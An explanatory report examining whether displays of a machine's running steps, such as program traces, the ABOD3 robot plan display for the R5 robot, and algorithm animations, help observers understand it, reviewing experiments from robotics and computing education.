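# Does Showing a Machine's Intermediate Steps While It Runs Help Observers Understand It?

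## What it means to show a machine at work

A run-time display presents a machine's intermediate operations, which are the steps it carries out between receiving its input and giving its output. A robot can show on a screen which of its goals is active, a program can print the values of its variables as they change, and a language model (a program that generates text) can show the reasoning it writes before its answer. The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, dates such displays to at least the 1960s, when computer scientists generated diagrams from running programs to find faults.

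Those programmers already knew roughly what their programs were supposed to do. Many of the people who now watch robots and language models do not, and researchers disagree about how much a display helps them. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2016) criticises the easy assumption that someone who can see a system knows how it works and can govern it.

### One search, shown four ways

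A program has to find the number 27 in a sorted list of eight numbers: 3, 8, 14, 21, 27, 35, 42, 58. Programmers usually count positions from 0, so 3 is at position 0 and 58 is at position 7. The program uses binary search. *Binary search* (Black, 2007), an entry in a US government dictionary of algorithms, defines the method as searching a sorted list by "repeatedly dividing the search interval in half". The program compares the target with the middle item, keeps the half where the target could still be, and repeats until it finds the target or has nothing left to search.

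Now suppose an observer knows none of this and sees only what a display provides.

(a) *The answer alone.* The screen shows "4". The observer can check this against the list, and after a few more answers can predict that a search for 42 will return 6. But a program that read the list from left to right would also return 4. If 21 and 27 are swapped, so that the list is out of order, the left-to-right program still finds 21. Binary search checks 27 in the middle, discards everything to its right, including 21, and reports that 21 is missing. An observer who has seen only answers cannot predict that failure.

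(b) *Raw memory changes.* The computer keeps the program's working values in numbered memory cells, and the display lists every change to them. Cell 7F18 becomes 00000011, 7F1C becomes 00010101, 7F10 becomes 00000100, and five more changes follow. The list includes every value the search computes. An expert who has the code could decode the first three entries as 3, 21 and 4. Anyone else might notice that 7F18 always changes just before 7F1C, and could predict that it will again, without knowing what the pattern is for.

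(c) *A step log with variable values* labels the values it shows. "Low" and "high" are the ends of the range still under search, and "middle" is their average, rounded down.

| Step | Low | High | Middle | Number there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 21 | 21 is below 27, so low becomes 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 35 is above 27, so high becomes 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 27 | Match: return 4 |

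An attentive observer can now predict that a search for 42 will examine 21, then 35, then 42, and may also foresee the trouble with the out-of-order list. To do so, they have to infer a general rule themselves, because the log contains only the three rows. The log also omits anything that did not happen in this run, such as what the program returns when the number is absent.

(d) *The stated goal, "halve the range that remains".* This is the shortest of the informative displays, and for some purposes the best. An observer can work out from it that a list of eight needs at most four comparisons and a list of a million at most twenty. They cannot tell which half the program will keep unless they also know that the list is in order. They also cannot tell whether the label matches what the program does, since somebody wrote the label. A display is *faithful* when it correctly represents the operations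 that produced the output, and a goal label can be clear without being faithful.

Many binary search programs contain a fault that none of the four displays would reveal on this list. In *Extra, Extra*, Joshua Bloch (2006) describes finding it in the search he had written for Java's standard library, where it had been for about nine years. The program computed the middle as (low + high) / 2. Java's ordinary whole numbers stop at 2,147,483,647, and on a list of roughly a billion items or more the sum can pass that limit, turn negative and crash the program. The same bug was in a textbook program that its author had proved correct and tested. On a list of eight the sum never exceeds 14, so the step log shows no error. The stated goal doesn't reveal the bug either, because it is what the programmer intended.

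### Traces, plan displays and timing

The step log is a *trace*, an ordered record of the steps taken in one run. The FDA's *Glossary of Computer System Software Development Terminology* repeats a definition from the IEEE, an engineering standards body, that says a trace shows the sequence of instructions, the names and values of variables, or both. The stream of memory changes is also a trace, but it is much harder to read.

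A *plan display* shows a system's goals or planned steps, often with the active one highlighted. "Halve the range that remains" would be a plan display with a single entry. *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017) describes a fuller one, ABOD3, a program that draws a robot's plan as a branching diagram. An element flashes when the robot's planning software calls it, glows according to how often the software has called it, and then dims over an interval that the user sets. A viewer can therefore see what is active now and, from the fading elements, what was active a moment ago.

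ABOD3 can display a robot's plan *live*, using data from the running robot, or *replayed*, using a recorded log. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) used it both ways with a small robot that searches a space for people. In one experiment, participants watched a video with the plan replayed in sync. In the other, they sat beside the robot's pen while a monitor showed the plan live.

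Timing matters much less for understanding a machine than for intervening in what it does. Creel points out that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet a person can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. The search for 27 ends long before anyone could read its first row, so any useful display of it is in practice a replay. But a replay comes too late for someone who wants to intervene, for example by stopping a robot.

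Every readable display also leaves things out, and the choice of what to show affects what observers can learn. A robot of this kind may call elements of its plan thousands of times a minute, and Theodorou and colleagues warn that a system that shows everything to everyone overloads its users. For their video, Wortham and colleagues hid the lower branches of the plan and showed mainly the robot's six top-level goals, including "Sleep", "Detect Human" and "Roam".

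### What there is to know about a program

Creel divides transparency, meaning the possibility of knowing how a computer system works, into three kinds, which can be used to sort these displays.

*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rule the system uses to turn inputs into outputs. For the search, that means knowing the halving rule and that the list must be in order.

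*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Bloch's bug is at this level because the algorithm is correct but one line of code implements it incorrectly.

*Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it actually ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. In Creel's example, cosmic rays flip bits in the equipment of a telescope carried by a balloon and corrupt the results. The same thing could happen during the search. Suppose that after step 2 a stray particle flips one bit in the cell that holds "high", changing it from 4 to 0. The low end of the range is now above the high end, so the search stops and the program reports that 27 is not in the list. The algorithm and the code are both correct, so only a record of that run would show what went wrong.

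Creel argues that a person can have any of these kinds of knowledge without the others. One example is the computer program Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used to prove that four colours are enough for any map. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) treats its algorithm and code as fully transparent, although in practice nobody can inspect the run. The list of memory changes is nearly the opposite, because it records a run completely but most readers cannot learn the algorithm or the code from it.

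Run-time displays mainly offer run transparency. A trace offers little else, while a plan display adds some functional transparency because its labels name what the steps are for. Neither shows the code, so observers have to infer the general rule. That inference calls for caution because, as Creel points out, being able to follow one path from an input to an output does not make the whole system transparent. The one path a person can follow might immediately print an error message.

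Her analysis considers only systems that puzzle skilled makers and users. She deliberately sets aside cases where people fail to understand because they lack training, but whether a display helps an ordinary observer also depends on the observer.

### What an observer can come to understand

Watching a machine at work may or may not give the observer what psychologists call a *mental model*, a working picture of what a system does and why, which a person uses to predict it. According to AURA Lab's *mental models*, Kenneth Craik introduced the idea in 1943, proposing that the mind carries a small-scale model of reality and runs it to anticipate events. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good mental model lets a user interpret a system, predict it, simulate it mentally and recognise its limits. By that standard, someone who can predict every step of the search but does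 not know that the list must be in order has a model with a serious gap. Wortham and colleagues set a lower standard, under which a model need not be entirely accurate so long as it predicts well enough to guide a person's own actions, though ideally the person would also know how inaccurate it might be.

"Understanding the machine" can mean at least three things, and a display may help with one and not another.

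A person may understand *one run*. They can explain why the program examined 35 second and why it returned 4.

Observers may understand *the mechanism in general*, and so be able to say what the program would do with a list it has never received. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* draws a similar distinction between understanding why something is so and understanding a whole subject matter. *Blinded by their Plight* (Teague and Lister, 2014) presents evidence that some beginning programmers can work through a short piece of code by hand, writing down each value correctly, and still cannot explain what the code does. *On the Cognitive Development of the Novice Programmer* (Lister, 2020) treats this as a stage that comes after learning to trace code and before learning to reason about it in general terms. If students can carry out the steps themselves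 without understanding the program's purpose, observers can presumably watch a machine carry them out without understanding it either.

Finally, a person may be able to *act* on what they know, for example by sorting the list before searching it, repairing the line that computes the middle, or switching the robot off in time. This ability does not automatically follow from the other two. A clerk who has learned only to sort first will use the search safely with almost no idea of how it works. An observer who understands the mechanism perfectly may still notice the fault too late to act. What a person needs to know also depends on their job. Creel argues that, for a program that diagnoses illness from patients' records, a step-by-step account of its operation would be useless to doctors, who want a reason for the diagnosis, but would help the engineers who maintain it.

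All of these differ from *feeling* that one understands, which researchers can record by asking people. In *SHRIMP* (2026), a study of people instructing a household robot, participants rated the system as more transparent when they could see and edit its plan, and 19 of them said that seeing the individual steps helped them understand the plan. These responses describe the participants' experience, and it would take a test to find out whether they could have predicted the robot's next move. In this report, *apparent understanding* means a feeling of having understood that is not matched by performance on a test.

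Observers' confidence that they understand a machine can change separately from the accuracy of their understanding. Wortham and colleagues asked people who watched their video whether they understood what the robot was trying to do, and also scored their descriptions of it for accuracy. With the plan display, 74% said they understood, compared with 68% without it, a difference well within chance. Accuracy scores were 3.39 out of 6 with the display and 1.86 without it. In that experiment, the display improved people's mental models but had little effect on their confidence. Critics of run-time displays expect them to raise confidence without improving accuracy.

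### Four answers

Some researchers hold that people who can see a machine's goals or steps form more accurate mental models than people who see only its behaviour. Others reply that people learn little from watching alone and have to do something with the display, such as predict the next step. A harsher view is that the display only makes people feel that they understand, which raises their confidence without making them better at judging the machine. Other researchers think raw operations need analysis first, because the individual steps of a system such as a large neural network mean nothing to a human reader until someone has worked out what the parts do.

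## The case that showing the running mechanism works

Programming teachers argued for run-time displays decades before the robot experiments at the University of Bath. A beginner whose program gives a wrong result can see the text that went in and the output that came out, but not the steps in between, where the mistake happened.

### The machine a beginner has to imagine

In the late 1970s a group in Edinburgh taught children and trainee primary-school teachers to program in Logo, a language for learners. *Notional Machines in Computing Education* (Fincher, Jeuring and colleagues, 2020) reports that pupils worked at teletypes that printed on a roll of paper, while the computer that ran Logo sat in the basement. There were no windows or icons to represent the machine, so the teachers drew it by hand. Their manual pictured a command as a worker who took in values through the ears, gave out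 results through the mouth and carried out actions with the hands.

The drawings depicted an idealised model of the computer rather than the real one, as the teachers intended. *The black box inside the glass box* (du Boulay, O'Shea and Monk, 1981) calls this model, which the programming language implies, a *notional machine*. Someone learning Logo can ignore circuits and memory addresses but has to know where a procedure gets its values. The paper recommends a notional machine with few parts, which interact in ways a beginner can easily understand, perhaps by analogy with something familiar. It also recommends letting learners watch selected parts of the machine in action. It calls the running account on the learner's terminal, in text or pictures, "commentary".

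Some teachers already used "glass box" for a more modest idea. An article in Creative Computing (1977) recommended short, clear programs whose inner workings students could read and learn from. But a beginner can read every line of a program and still not know what the computer does when it runs.

Sorva (2012), in a thesis reviewing how people learn to program, describes two obstacles that a display could plausibly remove.

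One difficulty of following a program by hand is remembering every value as it changes, and beginners often lose track. Some cope by remembering only the value that changed most recently, which works on the small programs of a first course but fails on larger ones. A display that lists the current values removes the need to remember them.

The other obstacle is a wrong rule that happens to fit the examples. Some students in one study that Sorva discusses believed that a loop, a block of code that repeats, begins by setting whichever variable it uses to zero. A loop that prints the numbers from 0 to 9 fits this rule, so it would not reveal their mistake. But if a variable called "total" holds 100 and a loop adds 1 to it ten times, these students would expect the answer 10. The output, 110, would show them that they had made a mistake. A display that reads 101 after the first pass would also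 show them that the loop had not set "total" to zero.

This is a good argument, but little research supports it. The Edinburgh group wanted to improve their pupils' mathematics and did not compare their way of teaching programming with any other. Some pupils found Logo harder than the group had expected. Fincher and colleagues, who include du Boulay, examined 226 papers that use the idea of a notional machine. Only 27% identified a particular notional machine or used one in teaching, and none tested the theory. Teachers adopted the practice anyway. In a 2002 survey that the review cites, more than three quarters of respondents used moving displays of programs, a category that includes algorithm animation.

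Sorva likewise found plenty of agreement that learners need to know how the machine works, but little research on whether this knowledge corrects particular misconceptions. The thesis describes one experiment in which ready-made diagrams of a program's state did not help beginners. Du Boulay (2004), in *Representation in learning computer science*, recalls how much effort went into traces for Prolog, a language that carries out complicated searches the programmer can't see. The traces had to show those searches explicitly and still make sense to a student, which is hard to do.

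### How R5 chooses what to do

Bath researchers Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) write in *Robot transparency* that even designers have difficulty working out what their own robots are doing just by watching them. Their remedy was to build a display into the robot. In *Why is my robot behaving like that?*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2016) define transparency as a mechanism that exposes a robot's decision making.

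Their test robot, R5, is the small people-finding robot introduced earlier, a cheap tracked vehicle with infrared sensors at its corners. Its moving head carries an ultrasonic range finder and a heat sensor. A robot of this kind might search a collapsed building. R5 has six *drives*, or possible goals. Each drive has a priority and a *releaser*, the condition that must hold before the robot can act on it. Wortham and colleagues list them from the highest priority to the lowest:

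| Drive | Releaser | What R5 then does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | R5 is near an obstacle and is not busy confirming a person | Shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, for example because R5 is jammed | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | R5 is moving but its head is not scanning | Starts scanning for obstacles |
| Detect Human | R5 has travelled far enough since it last confirmed a person, something is close ahead, and the heat sensor responds | Moves and flashes coloured lights to get a person to move about |
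| Emergency Avoid | The corner sensors pick up a nearby obstacle | Backs away and turns towards the clearer side |
| Roam | R5 is not asleep | Drives around, steering past obstacles |

Sleep's priority starts very low and climbs steadily until the robot has slept. The designers allowed R5 to sleep only near an obstacle because people could trip over a motionless robot in the middle of a floor.

The Instinct planner, a small program on the robot, chooses among the drives. When a releaser's condition holds, the planner starts working through the steps under that drive, but a higher-priority drive can interrupt it partway. Suppose R5 is roaming and approaches someone's legs. It detects something close ahead, its heat sensor responds, and it has not confirmed a person for a while. Detect Human has a higher priority than Roam, so R5 interrupts Roam and begins to move and flash its lights. If the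 person moves in response, the heat sensor keeps responding, and R5 treats this as confirmation. Then it goes back to roaming.

The planner sends a message about every element of the plan as it runs. Each message reports that an element has started, succeeded, failed, hit an error, remained in progress or read a sensor. The messages go over wifi to a server, which logs them with the time in milliseconds. ABOD3 highlights the box in its diagram that matches each message, and the time stamps keep its replays synchronised with the video.

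Someone watching R5 without the screen sees it stop, shuffle about and flash. With the screen, they also see "Detect Human" light up at that moment.

This display is probably faithful, because the messages come from the planner that selects the robot's actions, not from a separate program that composes an explanation afterwards. In a 2016 article for the World Economic Forum, Wortham argued for putting the mechanism in the robot's low-level code, "so it has to tell it like it is".

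Even so, the labels are the designers' words. R5 responds to warmth close ahead, whether from a human or a dog, and can't recognise a human. An observer who reads "Detect Human" and concludes that the robot can recognise people would be wrong about its ability, despite having learned its purpose.

### The two experiments

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a video of about five minutes of the robot R5 in a pen with various objects and a researcher. The team divided them into two groups with a similar mix of programmers, men and women. One group saw only the video, and the other saw it with the ABOD3 display.

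For the second experiment, the team put R5 in a pen at a science centre in Bristol for three days. They switched the monitor on for some periods and off for others. The analysis covers 55 adult visitors, who watched for at least three minutes and could keep watching while they filled in a questionnaire. The team did not explain the display to participants in either experiment.

Everyone answered four questions in their own words: what the robot's task was, why it stopped every so often, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. One researcher scored each answer 0 if it was wrong or missing, 1 if partly accurate and 2 if accurate.

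| | Video, robot only | Video, with display | In person, robot only | In person, with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Mean accuracy score | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 1.42 | 2.08 | 1.40 | 2.10 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Mean rating of its intelligence, out of 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

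Accuracy was much higher with the display in both experiments. If the display made no difference, gaps this large would occur by chance in about one in 150 runs of the video study and one in 770 runs of the other.

Researchers usually express the size of such a gap by dividing it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores are spread. In the video study, the gap is 1.53 points and the standard deviation, pooled across the two groups, is 1.79, giving an effect size of 0.86. In the in-person study, the gap is 1.63 and the standard deviation is 1.78, giving an effect size of 0.92. Both effects are large by the usual conventions. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had the display would outscore a randomly chosen person without it nearly three times in four.

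*What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016), the first report of the video study, gives an effect size of 0.53, but that figure doesn't match the averages and standard deviations printed beside it. The display almost certainly helped, but the groups were small enough to leave a lot of uncertainty about how much. A standard 95% range for the effect size runs from about 0.25 to 1.5 in the video study and from about 0.35 to 1.5 in the in-person one.

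Scores also varied more with the display than without it. Some people apparently learned a great deal from it, and others hardly anything.

### How far to trust the scores

The marker did not know who had written an answer or which group they were in. This is an important protection, but an answer that echoed the wording on the screen could still reveal its writer's group. Using one marker kept the standard consistent, but nobody can check whether a second person would have given the same marks. Wortham and colleagues deliberately kept the marking coarse because they were looking for a big difference in general understanding, not fine distinctions.

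The researchers left the question "Why does the robot stop every so often?" out of the video results. It was meant to be about sleeping, but many people thought it was about the short pauses in which R5 scans its surroundings. Leaving it out was reasonable, but ABOD3 highlighted "Sleep" every time the robot stood still with its lights off, and only one of the 23 people who had the display gave sleeping as the reason. For the in-person study, the researchers added "(when all its lights go out)" to the question, and six of the 55 participants answered correctly.

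That change makes the scoring scale unclear. Four questions worth two points each make a maximum of 8, but the paper gives the in-person scores as out of 6. If the true maximum was 8, the average score with the display was 44%, not 59%. The comparison between people with and without the display holds in either case.

Another weakness is that the team grouped people at the science centre by when they arrived. Those who had the display were younger on average (40 against 48), and more of them had science or technology degrees (nine of the 27, against five of the 28 without it). These differences probably don't explain the result, because the gain was about the same size in the video study, where the two groups were much more alike.

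A bigger doubt is that viewers could have done well by reading the six labels on the screen and ignoring when they lit up. The screen showed the words "Detect Human", and one of the questions asked what the robot's task was. To test whether the highlighting mattered, the team would have needed a third group with a printed list of the drives and no live display, but neither experiment had one. The team also didn't ask anyone to predict what R5 would do next. So the experiments support the claim that a display with readable labels gives people a better account of a robot, but they don't isolate the effect of seeing the mechanism run.

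### What observers still got wrong

Some participants who had the display invented goals for the robot, even though its actual goals were listed on the screen. Wortham and colleagues quote several who had science or technology degrees. One thought R5 was making a 3D map and might be about to throw something into a bucket. Another thought it was aiming for a black spot in a picture. A third wondered whether it was trying to work out how to complete an abstract picture in view. The researchers' explanation is that people without an accurate model make up a plausible story from the surroundings and from what they already know about robots.

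In the video study, people who saw the display were also more likely to say the robot was thinking (65% against 36%). The researchers had expected that exposing the machinery would make R5 seem less like a mind. They suggest that people assume moving around a room is easy and are surprised by how much planning it takes. But the difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the smaller difference at the science centre could easily be due to chance. Ratings of the robot's intelligence hardly changed in either study.

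The results for confidence support displays less clearly. In the video study, accuracy rose but confidence did not. At the science centre both rose, and 89% of people who saw the display said they understood what R5 was trying to do, although the average score was at most 59% of the marks. The two measures are not directly comparable, because a person can understand a robot's objective without knowing why its lights flash. But the gap is wide enough that many people may have overestimated their understanding.

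### Larger samples, a muttering robot and a phone

Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, extended the work to larger and more international samples through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Observers who could see the robot's internal state again formed significantly more accurate models of it. But accuracy did not exceed 59% in any experiment, and Wortham concludes that untrained observers' models remain inaccurate even with the display.

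The thesis also tested the effect of R5's appearance by giving it a simple bee-like cover. People found the bee more likeable and intelligent than the bare robot, although the two behaved almost identically. They also described the bee more accurately, perhaps because they were watching it more closely. They seem to have paid less attention to the display, which improved their accuracy less than it did for the bare robot.

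Speech can reach observers who can't look at a screen. Wortham and Rogers (2017), in *The Muttering Robot*, had a robot speak its choice of behaviour aloud as it acted. In their initial experiments, this improved observers' understanding about as much as the screen did. This suggests that the diagram on the screen is not essential, and that hearing the name of the current goal at the right moment accounts for most of the improvement.

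But speech also made people who watched the robot on video far more confident that they understood it, according to Wortham, who writes that "we might be more easily deceived by talking robots than silent ones".

In 2019 Alexandros Rotsidis, with Wortham and colleagues, moved the display to a phone. When the user points the camera at R5, the app draws the robot's plan beside it on the screen and highlights the active drives. Forty-five people watched the robot, about half of them with the app. The paper is inconsistent about which group had the app, so the figures here follow the labels in its results. App users rated R5 as more alive (3.27 versus 2.39 out of 5), livelier and friendlier, but were no more likely to say that it was thinking. Of the 20 app users who answered the question, 17 said they would trust a robot like R5 in their home, compared with 11 of the 20 non-users who answered.

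The study doesn't establish that the app gives people more accurate mental models, though that was its aim. The researchers asked participants what they thought the robot was doing and printed a few randomly picked answers without scoring them. Some app users did well, such as the one who wrote that R5 was exploring and trying to detect humans. Another wrote that it was "occasionally taking pictures". That answer is hard to reconcile with the researchers' suggestion that people trusted R5 more because the app let them see that it had no recording equipment. The study does show that a display can make people like and trust a robot more, whether or not they understand it.

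These studies all come from overlapping teams at one university, and most used the same small robot. Their results agree well, but agreement between independent groups using different machines would be stronger evidence. Rotsidis and colleagues planned to use Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot, next. They expected its human shape to mislead people whatever the display showed.

### Why R5 is a favourable case

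R5 suits this kind of display unusually well. Its top-level plan has six entries, which a person can read in a few seconds and keep in view. People wrote those entries and named them after purposes any adult recognises. The robot also moves slowly and its actions are visible, so an observer can check the label against the behaviour. For example, when "Detect Human" lights up, the coloured lights start to flash.

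The team could hide the detailed steps because the plan already had layers. Hiding steps only works if the system has a top layer that means something to people. The search program in the earlier example has such a layer if its programmer writes down the goal, but its stream of memory changes has none, and hiding entries would not create one.

Most importantly, the displayed plan controls R5. When the screen highlights Roam, the planner is running Roam, and if someone deleted that drive, the robot would stop roaming. Many displays lack this connection. A progress message may follow a script that has little to do with the work being done, and a language model's written reasoning may or may not determine its answer. Observers of R5 only had to understand an accurate account of the machine, and on average they still scored little more than half marks.

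## The case that watching alone teaches little

Visitors to the science centre in Bristol only looked at the R5 robot's display, and on average it helped them. Computer science teachers have tested a related kind of display, *algorithm animation*, for longer and with less encouraging results. These animations show a program's data changing as it runs. For the search for 27, an animation might draw the eight numbers as a row of boxes, with a bracket that shrinks at every step to mark the range still being searched.

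A 1981 film, *Sorting Out Sorting*, animated several sorting methods, and hundreds of other animations followed. *Algorithm Visualization* (Shaffer, Cooper and colleagues, 2010) reports that students consistently like them and almost all teachers approve of them. It is less clear whether students learn more from them. John Stasko of Georgia Tech, who built some of the best-known animation systems, helped run several of the experiments whose results disappointed supporters of animation. Many researchers concluded that people learn from what they do with a display, and that animation alone adds little.

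### Twenty-four experiments

Hundhausen, Douglas and Stasko (2002) collected 24 experiments in *A Meta-Study of Algorithm Visualization Effectiveness*. In 11 of them, students who had the visualization, or who used it in the way the experimenters expected to work better, did significantly better on a test.

The results seem more consistent when sorted by the theory of learning behind each experiment. Some experimenters assumed that a good picture transfers an expert's mental model to the viewer, so they concentrated on what the display showed. Others assumed that learners build their own understanding by being active, so they concentrated on what students did, such as choosing the data or answering questions. According to Taylor's (2006) doctoral thesis on algorithm animation, 30% of the experiments based on the quality of the picture found a significant benefit, compared with 71% of those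 based on activity. The rate was 50% for experiments on combining pictures with words, and the same for experiments on differences between learners.

This is a crude way to add up evidence, because it gives an experiment with a dozen students the same weight as one with a hundred and ignores the size of the benefit. The experiments also differed in their algorithms, students and tests, as well as in how active the students were. A better test would compare watching and doing within one experiment.

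### Watching and predicting

In *Evaluating animations as student aids in learning computer algorithms*, Byrne, Catrambone and Stasko (1999) report two experiments with algorithm animations. They had noticed that students watching an animation often anticipated its next move. Animation may help only because it prompts people to guess what comes next and then shows them whether they were right. If so, people who make the same guesses from still diagrams should learn just as much.

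In the first experiment, 88 students from outside computer science studied *depth-first search*, a way of exploring a network of points joined by lines. The search follows one path as far as it can, then backs up to the nearest point that still has an unexplored line. Suppose A is joined to B and C, and C is joined to D. The search goes from A to B, finds nothing further, backs up to A, and continues to C and then D.

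Everyone watched a six-minute lecture and read a short text. One group then watched the animation. Another watched it with a pause after each point so that they could predict which would come next. A third group made the same predictions from printed diagrams, and the experimenter corrected their mistakes. The last group only got more time with the text.

The second experiment used the same four kinds of training with 62 computer science students and a harder subject, the *binomial heap*, which stores items so that a program can quickly find the smallest. It keeps the items in branching structures called trees, whose sizes are always powers of two, and it joins any two trees of the same size. For example, a heap of three items has a tree of two and a tree of one. Adding a fourth item creates another tree of one, which joins the first to make a second tree of two. The two trees of two then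 join to make a tree of four. Students who made predictions had to draw the heap that an operation would produce.

| Training | Depth-first search: harder questions (out of 7) | Binomial heap: carrying out steps (out of 7) | Binomial heap: concepts (out of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animation, with predictions | 5.73 | 5.13 | 9.93 |
| Animation, watching only | 5.27 | 5.00 | 10.80 |
| Still diagrams, with predictions | 5.24 | 4.94 | 10.94 |
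| Extra time with the text | 4.50 | 4.00 | 9.94 |

On questions about carrying out the steps, students who had only the text did worst in both experiments, and the other three groups scored close together. A gap this large would occur by chance about once in 65 tries in the first experiment. In the second, it would occur about once in 18, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students who predicted with the animation did not do reliably better than those who predicted on paper. No kind of training made a difference on conceptual questions, such as how long an operation takes in the worst case.

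Byrne and colleagues suggest that students may have benefited from predicting rather than from the animation. The scores are consistent with this but don't establish it. Students who only watched the animation did as well as those who predicted on paper. Several watchers made predictions aloud without being asked, and nobody knows how many others predicted silently. As the researchers acknowledge, the text group lacked the clearer diagrams as well as the predictions, so the diagrams alone might explain its lower scores. The experiment had no group that studied the diagrams without predicting, which would have tested this.

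### The same heap as homework

In both experiments, the students studied first and then took the test without the animation. Kehoe, Stasko and Taylor (2001), in *Rethinking the evaluation of algorithm animations as learning aids*, suspected that this arrangement hid the animation's benefit. They gave 12 computer science graduate students the questions about the binomial heap at the start, and let them keep the learning materials open and take as long as they liked, as they would with homework. Six had animations they could step forwards and backwards, and the other six had still pictures of the key moments.

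The animation group averaged 20.5 correct answers out of 23, and the other group 16. Even with groups this small, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 35 tries. The two groups did about equally well on most questions, and the difference came mainly from four that asked students to carry out an operation on a particular heap and one about the similarity between heaps and binary arithmetic. (Adding a fourth item to a heap of three works like adding 1 to the binary number 11, where each pair of ones carries over to the next column.) All six students with the animation answered the binary arithmetic question correctly, but only one of the others did.

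The students used the animation to answer questions they already had, rather than simply watching it. Five of the six put it beside the text or the program's instructions and compared them closely. One went back and forth every 10 to 30 seconds, trying to work out which rule applied to the step on the screen.

But both groups were free to study actively, so the experiment measured how much animation added to active study. It doesn't show how much the activity itself contributed. Motivation may also explain part of the gap. The animation group seemed more relaxed, while one student in the other group joked that the session was "like torture". Kehoe and colleagues say that several students in the group without animation made half-hearted attempts at some of the last questions, and the gap between the groups came from the last five.

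In *Empirical Evidence that Algorithm Animation Promotes Understanding of Distributed Algorithms* (2002), Tudoreanu, Wu and colleagues reported that students who had the animation answered significantly more questions correctly. A distributed algorithm runs on several computers that coordinate by sending each other messages, so following it by hand means tracking many things at once. The team's changes included a three-dimensional view, legends explaining the symbols, and an attempt to remove "cognitive noise", which is anything that takes up attention without helping. Taylor, who worked on the study, adds that it used the homework format and gave the comparison group equivalent material without animation.

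Because the team made these changes together, nobody can tell which of them mattered. Tudoreanu's doctoral dissertation, *Economy of Interaction in Program Visualization*, attributes success to economy, meaning less information for viewers to take in and fewer tasks to perform. On that account, what students do explains only part of what they learn, because a cluttered animation can use up the effort they need for thinking.

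### Why a moving picture can fail to teach

Tversky, Morrison and Betrancourt (2002) argue in *Animation: Can It Facilitate?* that many animations are too fast or complicated for people to take in accurately. Readers can study a still diagram at their own pace, but an animation can be three steps further on while the viewer is still working out the first. The homework study offers some support, since five of the six students slowed the animation down. Shaffer and colleagues also describe experiments by Saraiya and others in which control over the pace helped more than any other feature tested.

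Beginners may also not know where to look. To follow a heap animation, a viewer has to know what the circles and lines stand for and which of several movements matters. The expert who designed the display can read it at a glance, but a beginner already needs some of the knowledge it is supposed to teach. Taylor describes an experiment in which people found it harder to locate simultaneous changes when the screen showed more objects. Labels and flashes helped them find the changes.

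In another experiment that Taylor describes, flashes and smooth movement helped people see what had changed and connect it with the right part of the program, but didn't help them solve problems about quicksort, the sorting method the animation showed. Rhodes (2007), in a thesis from the same research project, found more generally that such features can improve perception without improving comprehension. The quicksort study may have missed a benefit, because everyone could also explore the animation and read a description. Even so, it counts against the idea that a slower, clearer animation would solve the problem.

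Movement on the screen also may not reveal the reason for a step. When two trees slide together, a viewer sees that they joined but may not realise that they joined because they were the same size. In the binary search animation, the bracket jumps to the right half of the list, but this doesn't show that the program can ignore the left half only because the list is in order.

People can copy steps without understanding the reason for them, at least for a while. Byrne and colleagues cite experiments by Palmiter and Elkerton in which people learned computer tasks from animated demonstrations. At first they were faster and more accurate than people who had no animation, but a week later they had fallen behind. Kehoe and colleagues report the experimenters' explanation that the viewers may have been mimicking the procedure without thinking much about it.

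Tversky and colleagues also question some of the experiments in which animation did well. The moving version often contained information that the still pictures left out, so the extra information, rather than the movement, might explain the result. This objection applies to the homework study. Its still pictures showed only the key moments, while the animation also showed how each one led to the next. One student without the animation tried to draw the missing steps.

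### Six levels of engagement

In *Exploring the Role of Visualization and Engagement in Computer Science Education* (2002), a working group led by Thomas Naps proposed levels for ranking what learners do with a display. The examples in this table apply those levels to binary search.

| Level | What a learner might do |
|---|---|
| No viewing | Read about the method without seeing it run |
| Viewing | Watch the bracket shrink |
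| Responding | Say which number the program will examine next |
| Changing | Enter a different list, perhaps one that is out of order |
| Constructing | Make an animation of the search |
| Presenting | Show an animation to other people and discuss it with them |

Naps and colleagues predicted that viewing would teach no more than not viewing, and that each level of engagement beyond viewing would teach more than the one before. Later experiments give this ranking only mixed support.

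Asking students questions as they watch has had mixed results. A doctoral study by Duane Jarc compared students who only watched an animation with students who also answered questions about it as it ran. Those who only watched scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. In an experiment that Rhodes reviews, students who had to answer pop-up questions did somewhat better than others, but that difference was not significant either.

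Findings conflict on whether students learn more by entering their own data. Andrea Lawrence found that students who did so in a laboratory session learned more than students who watched prepared examples, and more than those who skipped the session. According to Shaffer and colleagues, the students who watched did slightly worse than students who had only heard the lecture. But Saraiya's team found that students who entered their own data did slightly worse than students who received good examples. Rhodes suggests that the students entering their own data may have had no introduction to the algorithm and may have typed in numbers at random.

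Even building an animation does not guarantee that someone understands the algorithm. Some Georgia Tech students told Taylor and colleagues in interviews that they had made elaborate animations, and received high grades for them, without fully understanding the algorithms. Several students said they fully understood one sorting method, Shellsort, only after watching a model animation in class.

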